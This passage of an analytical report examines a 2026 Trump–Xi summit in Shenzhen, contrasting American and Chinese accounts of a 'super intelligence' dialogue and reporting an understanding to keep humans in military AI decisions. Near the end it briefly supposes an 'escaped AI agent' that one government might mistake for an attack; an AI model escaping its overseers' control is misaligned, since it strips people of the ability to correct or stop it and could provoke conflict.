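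The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) both reported. China's foreign ministry did not confirm this. Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes a ministry spokesperson as saying that China attached importance to the American position and "respects their choice of the term". The Chinese phrase, in the Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國外交部：尊重美方“超級智能”提法* (2026), is 尊重美方的提法, "respects the American side's formulation". The spokesperson kept using 人工智能, the ordinary word for AI, and invited further discussion to "seek consensus". That invitation would be odd if the presidents had already agreed on the word, though it may have been about AI in general.

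China's reply politely answers a question about vocabulary and does not endorse superintelligence as a goal. Trump's "super intelligence" covers all AI, including systems far weaker than any human, which will mislead people who search official texts for the word. For example, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen and shared a strong interest in it, but had not gone into a definition. They may have discussed only AI in general, so the remark is not reliable evidence of Xi's view of machines that far exceed the best humans.

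Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. BigGo Finance reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. But in public, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi repeated that AI should remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

The next day Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, described a more specific understanding between the two leaders. He told CNBC that both wanted humans always to be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

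| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | China respects the American choice |
| Next round of the dialogue | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Controls on AI, as discussed in Shenzhen | Regulation could hamper innovation | AI should remain under human control |

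The military understanding addresses one of the dangers in the paper by Rendall and colleagues, that leaders might leave decisions about nuclear weapons to machines. Xi and Joe Biden had already affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use such weapons, so Bessent's version would extend the principle to other forces, though how far is uncertain. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes Bessent as wanting humans involved in "any military decisions" but ruling out autonomy only for "major military actions". A defence system that shoots down missiles by itself might break the broader rule but satisfy the narrower one. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

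None of the reported agreements limits the training of more powerful models or recursive self-improvement. If both governments prefer caution, the talks could help by making each less afraid that the other will rush. The incident channel could also keep one side from mistaking the other's escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack. If the governments are instead in a prisoner's dilemma, the talks would achieve much less, because neither can yet inspect the other's laboratories. Washington also tightened its restrictions on advanced chips just before the Shenzhen meeting, and Beijing may have learned more about American intentions from that than from anything Trump said there.

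The two governments have made more progress on easier subjects. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that early results could build trust. Qing Yuan had recommended the same approach in *Qiushi* three days before the summit.
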